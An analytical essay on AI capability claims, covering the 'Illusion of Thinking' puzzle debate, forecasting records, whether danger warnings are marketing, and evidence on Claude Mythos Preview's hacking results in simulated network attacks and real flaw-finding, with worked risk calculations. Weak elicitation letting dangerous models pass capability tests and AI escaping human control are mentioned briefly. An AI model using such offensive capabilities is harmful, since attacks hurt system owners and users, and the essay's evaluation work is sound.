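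One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg to hold disks temporarily. Only one disk can move at a time, and a larger disk can never go on a smaller one. A stack of *n* disks needs at least 2^*n* − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight. Beyond a certain size the models almost never succeeded, which Shojaee and colleagues called a "complete accuracy collapse". Near that point the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution method didn't help. The team suggested that current approaches might face fundamental barriers to general reasoning, but acknowledged that puzzles were "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks".

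The paper received wide press coverage. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised neural networks since the 1990s, called the paper "pretty devastating" in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* and judged the chances of such models reaching AGI "truly remote". He conceded that many people also fail with eight disks, but argued that a computer should do better than people at tedious work. Willison thought the paper got "way more attention than it warranted" because its title appealed to people who already considered language models overhyped.

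Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, found a serious mistake in another of the puzzles, River Crossing, where pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet Apple's team counted these cases as failures. But the mistake doesn't explain all of the poor results, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs, which can cross in 11 moves.

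Lawsen's explanation for the Hanoi failures is weaker. An early draft attributed them to the limit on answer length. By Lawsen's corrected figures, the limit left room for at least 12 disks, and most models failed before nine. Lawsen now argues that the models stopped early rather than running out of room, and cites one that wrote that it would shorten its answer to keep it from getting too long. When Lawsen asked for a program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks, several models nearly always succeeded, though Lawsen ran few trials. Such programs are freely available online, so the models may have memorized one.

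Accuracy can also collapse suddenly without any change in reasoning ability. If a model makes each move correctly 99% of the time, it will solve the puzzle 73% of the time with five disks (0.99^31), 28% with seven, 8% with eight and less than 1% with nine. A constant error rate can't be the whole explanation, because the first error would then come at about the same move on average, however many disks there were. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first error after move 100 with ten disks but before move 50 with 12.

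Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and found that each side was partly right. They used only solvable versions of River Crossing, and the model could handle 100 pairs with a boat that held four but struggled with four or five pairs when the boat held three. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time so that length wouldn't matter, but the model still began to fail at about eight disks.

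Later in 2025, other researchers made progress by changing the system around the model. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* describes a system that splits a task into tiny steps. The system made more than a million moves without an error, enough to solve the puzzle with 20 disks. Its designers agreed with Apple's team that a model working alone would almost certainly make a mistake in such a long sequence.

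Apple's finding that early-2025 models were unreliable over long sequences therefore still holds, except on the puzzles that had no solution. Its suggestion that the models face fundamental barriers now looks much weaker. A month after the paper appeared, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which requires original proofs. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in six of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. Human experts would need about 20 hours for the same attack.

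### Forecasts that were too slow, and too fast

Forecasters have also underestimated recent progress. The UK AI Security Institute tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can reliably complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had lowered that estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" even the faster trend. It was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump, and the two models had solved so much of the institute's test suite that the institute could no longer measure their abilities precisely.

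In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, to forecast four measures of AI progress. It scored the forecasts in 2025 and found that the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. The experts gave an AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 a probability of 8.6%, and the superforecasters 2.3%. Four questions make a small sample, and all of them concerned tests with clear right answers, where progress has been especially fast.

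Longer-range forecasts have moved earlier too, but they depend heavily on the wording of the question. Sarma and colleagues describe a large survey of AI researchers in which the median forecast for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous survey. The median for full automation of human labour, which sounds similar, was 2116. Rewording a question without changing the definition can move the answer by 10 to 15 years, about as much as the shift between the surveys.

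On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, sharply shortened its forecasts. All of the update's authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast gave only even odds that it would arrive before 2029. The new forecast may also be wrong. In December 2025, the group had moved its dates later, and the main evidence for the new forecast is an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up one company's research, which is very hard to measure.

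Some famous forecasts were much too early. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Hospitals still need radiologists a decade later. People remember these predictions because they were very wrong, so the examples don't show how often forecasts are too early.

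Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated how quickly AI would improve on specific tests, while several older ones overestimated how quickly it would replace human workers. Both patterns could continue, because a model can pass an exam years before an employer can give it the whole job. Sarma and colleagues warn that too few of the dates forecast for AGI have passed for anyone to know which forecasting methods work.

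### Does playing AI down make people safer?

Some researchers may emphasise a model's limits, hoping that companies will deploy it less. Bowman argues that this can backfire, because a system can be useful to its owner and still harm someone else. Suppose an employer uses AI to screen job applications, and a researcher warns that the software doesn't understand language and discriminates against some applicants. The employer sees that the software saves time and dismisses the first warning. The employer then has less reason to trust the researcher about the discrimination, which is harder to see.

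Bowman doesn't measure how often this happens, and a careful employer might check the second claim anyway. But the argument is plausible, especially when the critic's broad claim is easy to disprove and the specific one is hard to check.

Sceptics reasonably reply that buyers should discount what a seller says about its own product. Bowman partly agrees, arguing that it is rational to be very sceptical of new benchmark scores when impressive ones have so often led to disappointment.

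Sceptics can also argue that AI looks better on tasks with checkable answers than on open-ended ones. Developers train reasoning models partly by rewarding answers that a computer can verify, and benchmark designers prefer such tasks because they are easy to score. A model could therefore improve quickly on benchmarks and much more slowly at work that requires judgement. The security company XBOW found some evidence of this in Mythos Preview, which it rated good or excellent at finding security flaws, but only "fair" on a test of threat modelling and "mediocre" at judging whether commands were safe.

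Benchmark errors can understate a model's ability as well as overstate it. Landgrebe and Smith cite OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark. OpenAI examined 138 problems that a strong model had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found signs that models had memorised some answers, which can inflate scores.

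Landgrebe and Smith also point out that leading models scored only about 23% on SWE-bench Pro, a successor whose tasks they acknowledge were longer and more difficult. But those scores date from the benchmark's release in September 2025, more than a year before their essay, so they are weak evidence of what models could do in October 2026.

The difference between checkable and open-ended tasks is a good reason to doubt that a model can run a company or replace a doctor, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it can hack, because a computer can check whether a break-in worked. Hacking is therefore among the skills that training on checkable tasks should improve fastest.

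## Are warnings of danger a sales pitch?

AI companies have warned more urgently about hacking than about any other AI skill, and some critics regard those warnings as advertising. Developers usually gain by playing down a danger, but the critics argue that they can also gain by playing it up, because customers may want a product that sounds powerful enough to be dangerous.

In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) argues that a warning can be sincere and still sell. Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, published the piece in October, a few weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public. It was a response to Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had resigned in September. Coxon had written that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was no marketing stunt. According to Serazio,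 AI companies need enormous investment for a business that may never be profitable, so they have to convince investors that their technology is the most powerful in history. Serazio reasons that an AI capable of wiping out civilisation could surely also handle routine work such as answering emails.

Other critics suspect a political motive. Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, warned that the more immediate danger was letting the people who build AI decide how to govern it. If governments believe that only a few careful companies can handle a dangerous product, they may write rules that shut out everyone else. Some critics also complain that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI is already causing, such as plagiarism.

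Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay about academics and journalists who accept a company's boasts but present them as dangers. For example, a social media company tells advertisers that it can steer what people buy, and a critic then warns that it can control minds. Both assume that the steering works, which the company may never have shown. But accepting a company's claim is a mistake only if the company has exaggerated. Campaigners against nuclear weapons, for instance, are right to assume that the weapons are powerful.

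### The precedent of GPT-2

Sceptics often bring up GPT-2, a language model OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI at first released only a small version because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The model was weak by today's standards. A reader's comment on *Against Credulous AI Hype*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, described "too dangerous to release" as a marketing strategy that OpenAI had already used for GPT-2.

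OpenAI got a lot of press from its decision to release the model in stages. It had no product to sell at the time, but it set up a profit-making arm a month later and raised $1 billion from Microsoft in July. However, it had also called the staged release an experiment and admitted that it might be the wrong choice. The harm it described was cheap, convincing fake text, and later models made such text common. OpenAI was wrong about how much damage this model would do, but its concern about the technology was reasonable.

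### Alexander's reply

Alexander (2026), a blogger who has written about AI risk for many years, called all of these stories about corporate motives "clearly false" in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* and gave three reasons.

The first reason to doubt that the warnings are a sales pitch is that experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at major AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and 72% wanted safety research to get higher priority. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI full-time. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Yann LeCun, who does have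 a stake because he runs an AI company worth $3 billion, says he isn't worried.

The second reason is that the companies' leaders held these views before they had anything to sell. In 2013, when he didn't work in the technology industry, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei discussed the risk of superintelligence destroying humanity. In a 2017 interview, when he worked at OpenAI, he said he hoped AI developers could be made to cooperate on safety and feared an arms race if they didn't.

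These two arguments are strong evidence against a conspiracy. They don't rebut Serazio's claim that the warnings help to sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to. They also concern AI's long-term danger, so they can't show that a company has described a particular model accurately. A founder who has expected dangerous AI since 2013 may be quicker than others to see danger in an ambiguous test result.

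Alexander's third reason is that such plots would be "incredibly dumb". A company that calls its product a threat to humanity invites regulation, public hostility and lawsuits, and there are surely safer ways to advertise software. But this argument is weaker than Alexander suggests, because a warning can hurt a company in some ways and still benefit it overall. Investors bought Anthropic's shares in November after months of such warnings, though they may have bought them despite the warnings.

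Critics of AI warnings can have motives too. Johnston (2026) argues in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that, to keep AI unregulated, industry insiders and political groups have been promoting the idea that the warnings are a ploy. Johnston concedes that well-funded groups are also promoting the warnings.

Not everyone who warns about AI sides with the companies. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced that the group had signed a statement attacking Anthropic's "safety" branding. The statement accused Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. The group would be unlikely to publish this just before trading began if its warnings were meant to help Anthropic sell shares.

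### The warnings in court

Campaigners have begun to use AI companies' warnings against them. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI in a San Francisco court on 12 November. The groups want a judge to stop the five companies from developing or deploying new models. They cite as evidence cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own statements that AI might one day destroy humanity. Amodei, for example, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four.

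The groups rely on a California law against unfair competition, and the court hasn't decided whether they are right. Even a weak lawsuit costs money to fight, so every public warning now carries some legal risk. But a company that sells shares also has a legal reason to issue warnings, because it is harder for investors to sue over a danger the company has already described to them.

The suit is also some evidence against the criticism that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. The plaintiffs, who include online safety and consumer groups, cite both hacking incidents that have already happened and a possible permanent loss of control. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October likewise cited both harm to teenagers and the risks of self-improving models.

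### A self-serving warning can be true

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. Suppose also that the developer would issue a warning 90% of the time if the model were dangerous and 60% of the time if it were harmless, because warnings attract attention. After hearing a warning, the listener should put the chance of danger at 0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 27%.

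A developer's warning that its model is dangerous is weak evidence because the developer has a motive to give it, but it should still raise our estimate of the danger. The estimate should fall only if developers warn about harmless models more often than about dangerous ones, which even the harshest critics don't claim. A self-serving warning is therefore no reason to feel safer, but anyone who hears one needs to look for evidence that doesn't depend on the developer's word. The best-documented attempt to find such evidence concerns Claude Mythos Preview.

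### Anthropic's claim about Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it didn't plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) stated that AI could now outdo all but the most skilled people at finding flaws in software and turning them into working attacks. Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

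Project Glasswing gave Apple, Google, Microsoft, other large companies and more than 40 organisations that maintain important software access to the model so that they could repair their systems before other developers' models caught up. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, participants could pay a published price to keep using the model, so Anthropic had restricted sales but not ruled them out.

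*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) sets out Anthropic's technical evidence. In one test, models tried to exploit flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser. Anthropic's previous best model, Opus 4.6, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. In a search of the OpenBSD operating system, which has a reputation for security, Mythos Preview found a flaw that people had missed for 27 years. That search took about a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000.

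Carlini and colleagues couldn't describe most of the flaws because more than 99% of them were still unfixed, and they admitted that this made some of their claims hard to verify. For some of the secret reports, they published a hash, a string of characters that works like a fingerprint. The hash reveals nothing about the report, but once Anthropic publishes the report, anyone can check that the two match. A match would prove that Anthropic had the report in April, but not that the flaw was serious or that only Mythos Preview could have found it.

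### The sceptics

In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus guessed that the danger from Anthropic's Mythos model was "probably not as bad as they say". Like most other critics, he had no access to the model. He gave Anthropic credit for holding it back, and endorsed a friend's remark that outsiders can't tell real concern from fearmongering used as marketing. He concluded that governments should oversee what companies release, which would make sense whether or not this warning was exaggerated.

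*Against Credulous AI Hype* makes a more specific criticism of the claim that Mythos Preview could exploit Firefox flaws 72% of the time. Anthropic ran the test on a copy of the browser's code that lacked some of its critical defences. Nearly all the successes relied on the same two flaws, and when Anthropic removed these, the full success rate dropped to 4.4%. This is a good reason not to read 72% as the chance of breaking into an ordinary person's browser. But 4.4% is several times what Opus 4.6 managed with both flaws present, so there was still an improvement, though a smaller one than the 72% figure implies.

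The post also suggests that Anthropic may have announced a model that wasn't ready for sale in order to excite investors. It cites research by the security company Aisle, in which much smaller models recognised many of the flaws that Anthropic had publicised. Another forum member replied that Aisle had picked out the relevant code for the models and hadn't reported how often they raised false alarms. Aisle also sells the tools that surround a model, so it gains if people think the model itself matters less.

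### The government's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was in a much better position to judge because it had access to the model. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

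AISI called this a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly, but it was more cautious than Anthropic about what the results meant. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended company networks once someone had given it a way in, but AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one. The model also failed to finish a second simulated attack, on an industrial control system.

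AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed the company attack in six of ten attempts and the industrial attack in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the company attack in three of ten.

These samples are small. If two equally good models completed nine of twenty attempts between them, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more about 37% of the time. So the retest is good evidence that Mythos Preview could finish both attacks, but weak evidence that it was better than GPT-5.5.

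### Seven months ahead

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reduced this problem by combining results from about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test how well a model exploits flaws, into a single index. Scores had risen along a fairly straight line since early 2025. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

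Seven months is a large jump in a field where AISI had estimated that abilities double every few months. But the evidence is less independent of Anthropic than it looks. Epoch AI says that much of the improvement came from AISI's simulated attacks and three benchmarks, ExploitGym, ExploitBench and SCONE-Bench. Anthropic built SCONE-Bench and supported the development of the other two, and a developer that helps create benchmarks can influence which skills they measure. The scores may still be accurate, and AISI's tests support the same conclusion.

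Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws, because public benchmarks could no longer measure that skill in the best models. It concluded that the model was very good at finding them, perhaps as good as an elite researcher, but that earlier models had already been very good too. The clearest gains were fewer false alarms and more accurate judgments of how serious a flaw was. Those gains matter because somebody has to check every report.

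### Why informed people disagreed

Epoch AI also explains why well-informed people had reached opposite conclusions. Some had seen results for an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5. For example, AISI tested the early version on its company attack, and it succeeded three times in ten, the same as GPT-5.5.

Many benchmarks had also become too easy to show differences between models. AISI's set of short exercises included six that would take a human expert at least eight hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and also the sixth when AISI let it write for longer. Two models that both score near 100% may still have very different abilities.

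Money was the third cause of confusion. Across 21 large software organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The increase coincided with both the release of Mythos Preview and Anthropic's offer of $100 million in credits. An older model might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running it.

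Firefox's record gives some idea of how much each factor contributed. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on global problems, reports that Firefox's developers fixed about 25 security flaws a month in 2025. They fixed about 65 a month in February and March 2026, when they used Opus 4.6 with better tools, and 423 in April, with Mythos Preview. Wiblin reads this as evidence that both the tools and the new model made a large difference. That is plausible, but nobody can say how large without knowing how much computing went into each search.

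Wiblin had helped spread the alarm. In an April video he described Mythos Preview as "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth". He later withdrew that line because Anthropic hadn't published enough evidence for it and some devices, such as iPhones, are very hard to break into. This is a fairly pure case of criti-hype, since his claim went further than Anthropic's own and he was trying to warn people.

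Wiblin put the chance that people had overstated the model's abilities at "50/50", but argued that this mattered less than it seemed. A bank protecting its systems needs to know what the best models can do, regardless of how much of the improvement came from the latest one. If GPT-5.5 or a cheaper model with good tools can do the same things, more attackers will soon be able to do them too, and the bank has more reason to hurry. That argument doesn't excuse exaggeration by Anthropic, since customers and investors care which company is ahead. But many sceptics wrongly inferred "there is little to worry about" from "other models can do this too".

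### One flaw in curl

The best-known evidence for the sceptics comes from curl, a free data-transfer tool that runs on billions of phones, cars and servers. *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a scan of curl's 176,000 lines of code by someone with access to Mythos Preview. The model's report listed five "confirmed" security flaws. Stenberg, who founded curl and still leads its development, checked them with colleagues and accepted one, of low severity. Of the other four, three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. The report also listed about twenty other bugs, nearly all of them real.

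Stenberg concluded that the hype around Mythos Preview "was primarily marketing". Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, and he saw no sign that the new model was much better. But he also wrote that AI tools in general were far better at finding flaws than any earlier software, and that projects that hadn't used them would probably find a huge number of flaws. People who quoted only his remark about marketing wrongly made him sound like a critic of AI hacking abilities.

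One possible excuse for the model is that the earlier tools had left little to find. Later results make that less convincing.

| Date in 2026 | Who or what searched curl | Flaws | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Mythos Preview | 1 | Low |
| June | A community effort after the Mythos scan | 18 | 4 medium, 14 low |
| October | Aisle (18 of the 22) and others | 22 | 1 high, the rest lower |
| November | Anthropic's OSS Scanner | 45 reported, 41 of them real problems | 1 medium, 44 low, by Anthropic's rating |

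SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* (2026) reports that one of the flaws fixed in June dated from 2001, so it was in the code when Mythos Preview scanned it. Aisle found that flaw and several others. According to Stenberg's *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026), Aisle's AI tools and staff had found 35 published flaws in curl by October, more than any other group or person. Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) rated one flaw fixed in the October release "high", a rating curl had given only two others since 2021.

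Mythos Preview therefore missed flaws that other searchers soon found, but that doesn't show it couldn't have found them. Stenberg accepted an offer of direct access but never received it, and nobody has said how long the scan ran or how much it cost. One scan by an unnamed person is a weak test of what a model can do, and it would be a poor basis for declaring the model harmless.

The November search was larger, but its findings were no more alarming. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes 45 reports sent in one email by a free Anthropic scanning service that uses an undisclosed model. Stenberg found that most of the reports were of real problems, but "trivial" ones that no user had ever run into, and was considering whether to leave the programme.

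The curl case also tests only half of Anthropic's claim, the half about finding flaws. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (May 2026) that Anthropic had worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks. Epoch AI's index supports them on this. But Anthropic's April announcement prominently featured the thousands of flaws the model had found, so it was reasonable for critics to check that part.

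### Many flaws found, few fixed

By 22 May, Mythos Preview had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported 23,019 possible flaws, according to Anthropic's update on *Project Glasswing* (2026). The model rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 90.6% as real flaws and 62.4% as high or critical.

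In April, Carlini and colleagues had reported a more flattering figure, with expert contractors agreeing exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. The two samples may have differed in other ways, but more than a third of the supposedly serious flaws in the larger one turned out to be milder or not real. Even so, reviewers had confirmed 1,094 serious flaws. If the rest of the 6,202 were confirmed at the same rate, the total would be about 3,900, so Anthropic's claim to have found "thousands" looks sound.

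Repairs went much more slowly. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to developers, who had fixed 75. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) gives a later count by the security firm VulnCheck. In November, Anthropic's public ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to developers, so about 4% had a recorded fix.

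Anthropic gave three explanations in May: developers normally have 90 days to respond, some fix flaws without announcing it, and many were already overloaded. Some developers had asked Anthropic to slow down. The 90-day period was a weaker explanation by November, though new reports kept arriving.

The low count weakens Anthropic's case that early access would give defenders a lasting advantage, because an attacker's model could still find the flaws that the model has found and nobody has fixed. It doesn't show that the flaws were imaginary, since a volunteer may take months to repair a real one.

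### After the wider release

Anthropic's restrictions didn't last long. On 2 June, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would get access. On 9 June, nine weeks after the original announcement, the company launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class that anyone could use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Eighteen days before that launch, Anthropic had written that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. We can't tell from the dates alone whether its safeguards improved quickly or it relaxed its standard under commercial pressure.

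Anthropic had also predicted in April that other developers would soon have similar models, and they did. GPT-5.5 nearly matched Anthropic's model within weeks, and in September OpenAI gave Astra its highest danger rating for hacking.

Critics pointed out that no catastrophe had followed the launch of GPT-5.5. Wiblin replied that its safeguards might be working, that victims might not yet have noticed attacks, that criminals might be slow to change their methods, or that GPT-5.5 might be weaker than Mythos Preview. The last explanation would support Anthropic's claim, so the lack of a catastrophe can't settle the dispute. Fable 5 also launched with safeguards, so its launch didn't show what would happen if everyone had the unrestricted model. The worst break-ins that AI companies disclosed later in 2026 came from their own tests.

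Broader figures suggest the problem is growing but not out of control. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 software flaws were publicly recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI and says that attackers still exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws. At that steady rate, the number of exploited flaws would have risen from fewer than 700 to roughly 1,400. These figures cover every AI model and every kind of attacker, so they can't show how much of the increase is due to Mythos Preview or its successors.

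## How do overclaiming and underclaiming each bias a risk assessment?

A risk assessment combines a starting estimate with new evidence, so it goes wrong when the assessor misjudges how strong the evidence is. The two examples below use made-up numbers to show how large that error can be. A government starts with a 20% estimate that a new model is dangerous in the first example, and that a developer has made a real leap in ability in the second.

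### A pass on a weak test

Suppose a developer reports that a new model passed a dangerous-capability test, meaning that testers found no dangerous ability. Suppose also that harmless models pass this test 95% of the time and dangerous ones 5% of the time, and that 20 of every 100 models tested are dangerous. Of those 100 models, 76 harmless ones and 1 dangerous one would pass, so a model that passed has a 1 in 77 chance, or 1.3%, of being dangerous.

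Now suppose the testers put so little effort into elicitation that a dangerous model passes half the time. Ten dangerous models pass along with the 76 harmless ones, so a model that passes has a 10 in 86, or 11.6%, chance of being dangerous. A government that mistakes this test for the first one understates the risk ninefold. It could easily make this mistake, because "the model passed" would appear in both system cards. In practice, differences in elicitation have produced scores as far apart as 5% and 71% on Meta's hacking tests.

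Weak elicitation affects alarming results much less than reassuring ones. If a model fails the strong test, the chance that it is dangerous is 19 in 23, or 83%. If it fails the weak test, the chance is 10 in 14, or 71%. A government can therefore take an alarming result seriously even from a careless tester, but it needs to know how hard the testers tried before it relies on a reassuring one.

The 20% starting estimate is a guess, but the size of the error doesn't depend much on it. With a starting estimate of 5%, the risk after a pass is 0.3% on the strong test and 2.7% on the weak one. With a starting estimate of 50%, the figures are 5% and 34%. Mistaking the weak test for the strong one understates the risk by a factor of seven to ten in each case.

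### An announcement that may be hype

In the second example, developers announce 90% of real leaps in ability. Suppose they also announce a leap for 10% of the models that haven't made one. If 20 of 100 models have made a real leap, developers will make 18 true announcements and 8 false ones, so the chance that an announced leap is real is 18 in 26, or 69%.

If developers instead announce a leap for 60% of the models that haven't made one, there are 48 false announcements, and the chance that an announced leap is real is 27%, as in the earlier example of a self-serving warning. The hype adds 40 false announcements and makes the true ones less informative. A developer with a real leap then has to offer evidence that a developer without one couldn't easily produce, such as a successful attack in front of outside testers.

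Sceptics can make the opposite mistake. If a developer is careful about what it announces but sceptics assume it hypes everything, they will put the chance at 27% when it should be 69%. Much of the argument over Mythos Preview was about whether Anthropic was careful or prone to hype.

### When the mistake changes the decision

If a miss is *r* times as bad as an unneeded precaution, the precaution is worth taking when the risk is above 1/(1 + *r*). For example, in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, a doctor is willing to do up to ten biopsies to find one serious cancer, and so orders a biopsy whenever the risk is above 10%. At 10% the odds are 1 to 9, so the doctor considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* describes a man who would accept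 a biopsy only at a risk of 20% or more, so he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

If missing a dangerous model is nine times as bad as restricting a harmless one, the government should restrict any model with more than a 10% chance of being dangerous. It should release a model that passed the strong test, which has a 1.3% chance, and restrict one that passed the weak test, which has an 11.6% chance, so mistaking one test for the other would reverse its decision.

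The table shows the total loss from four policies applied to the same 100 models. Restricting a harmless model counts as a loss of 1 unit, and each of the last four columns shows the total for a different loss from releasing a dangerous one.

| Policy | Dangerous models released | Harmless models restricted | Miss costs 4 | Miss costs 9 | Miss costs 50 | Miss costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
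| Release every model | 20 | 0 | 80 | 180 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Restrict every model | 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Release those that pass the strong test | 1 | 4 | 8 | 13 | 54 | 104 |
| Release those that pass the weak test | 10 | 4 | 44 | 94 | 504 | 1,004 |

When a miss does 9 times as much harm as an unneeded restriction, relying on the weak test is slightly worse than restricting every model without testing. A government that understood the weak test would therefore restrict the model whatever the result. The strong test cuts the total harm from 80 to 13, counting each unneeded restriction as 1. If a miss does only 4 times as much harm as an unneeded restriction, even the weak test is worth using, and if it does 100 times as much, the strong test isn't good enough to justify a release. Confusing the two tests reverses the decision on releasing a model that passes whenever a miss does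 between 7.6 and 76 times as much harm as an unneeded restriction.

Misjudging an announcement is less likely to change a decision when the danger is severe. The difference between 27% and 69% matters only if ignoring a real leap is between 0.4 and 2.7 times as harmful as reacting to a false one. That may well be true for a customer deciding whether to pay for a better model. For a government worried about a catastrophe, ignoring a real leap is probably more harmful than that, so it should prepare at either figure. If its threshold for preparing is 10%, it should have started before the developer announced anything, when the probability was already 20%.

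These results depend on the optimistic assumption that a restriction prevents all the harm. If it prevents only a third, because attackers can soon get a similar model elsewhere, the benefit of restricting a dangerous model falls from 9 units to 3 and the threshold rises from 10% to 25%. Restricting the model that passed the weak test would no longer be worthwhile. People who agree about how dangerous a model is can therefore disagree about whether to restrict it.

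### What each error leads people to do

Exaggerated claims about a product's usefulness can lead customers to rely on it when it doesn't work well enough. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give an example in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). A tool from the medical software company Epic was supposed to warn hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but it missed two-thirds of cases. A hospital that trusted the tool might have watched its patients less closely than a hospital without it.

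Underclaiming usefulness also harms people, though they may never know it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, cite resistance to self-driving cars that they consider safer than human drivers. If they are right, some people die in crashes that the cars would have prevented.

Overclaimed danger can lead governments to restrict something useful. Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) describes how the US government once treated encryption software as a threat because criminals could use it to hide their messages. Officials limited its export, proposed a way for the government to read all private communications, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back these restrictions,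 and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Criminals do use encryption, so the danger was real, but the restrictions would have done far more harm than officials expected.

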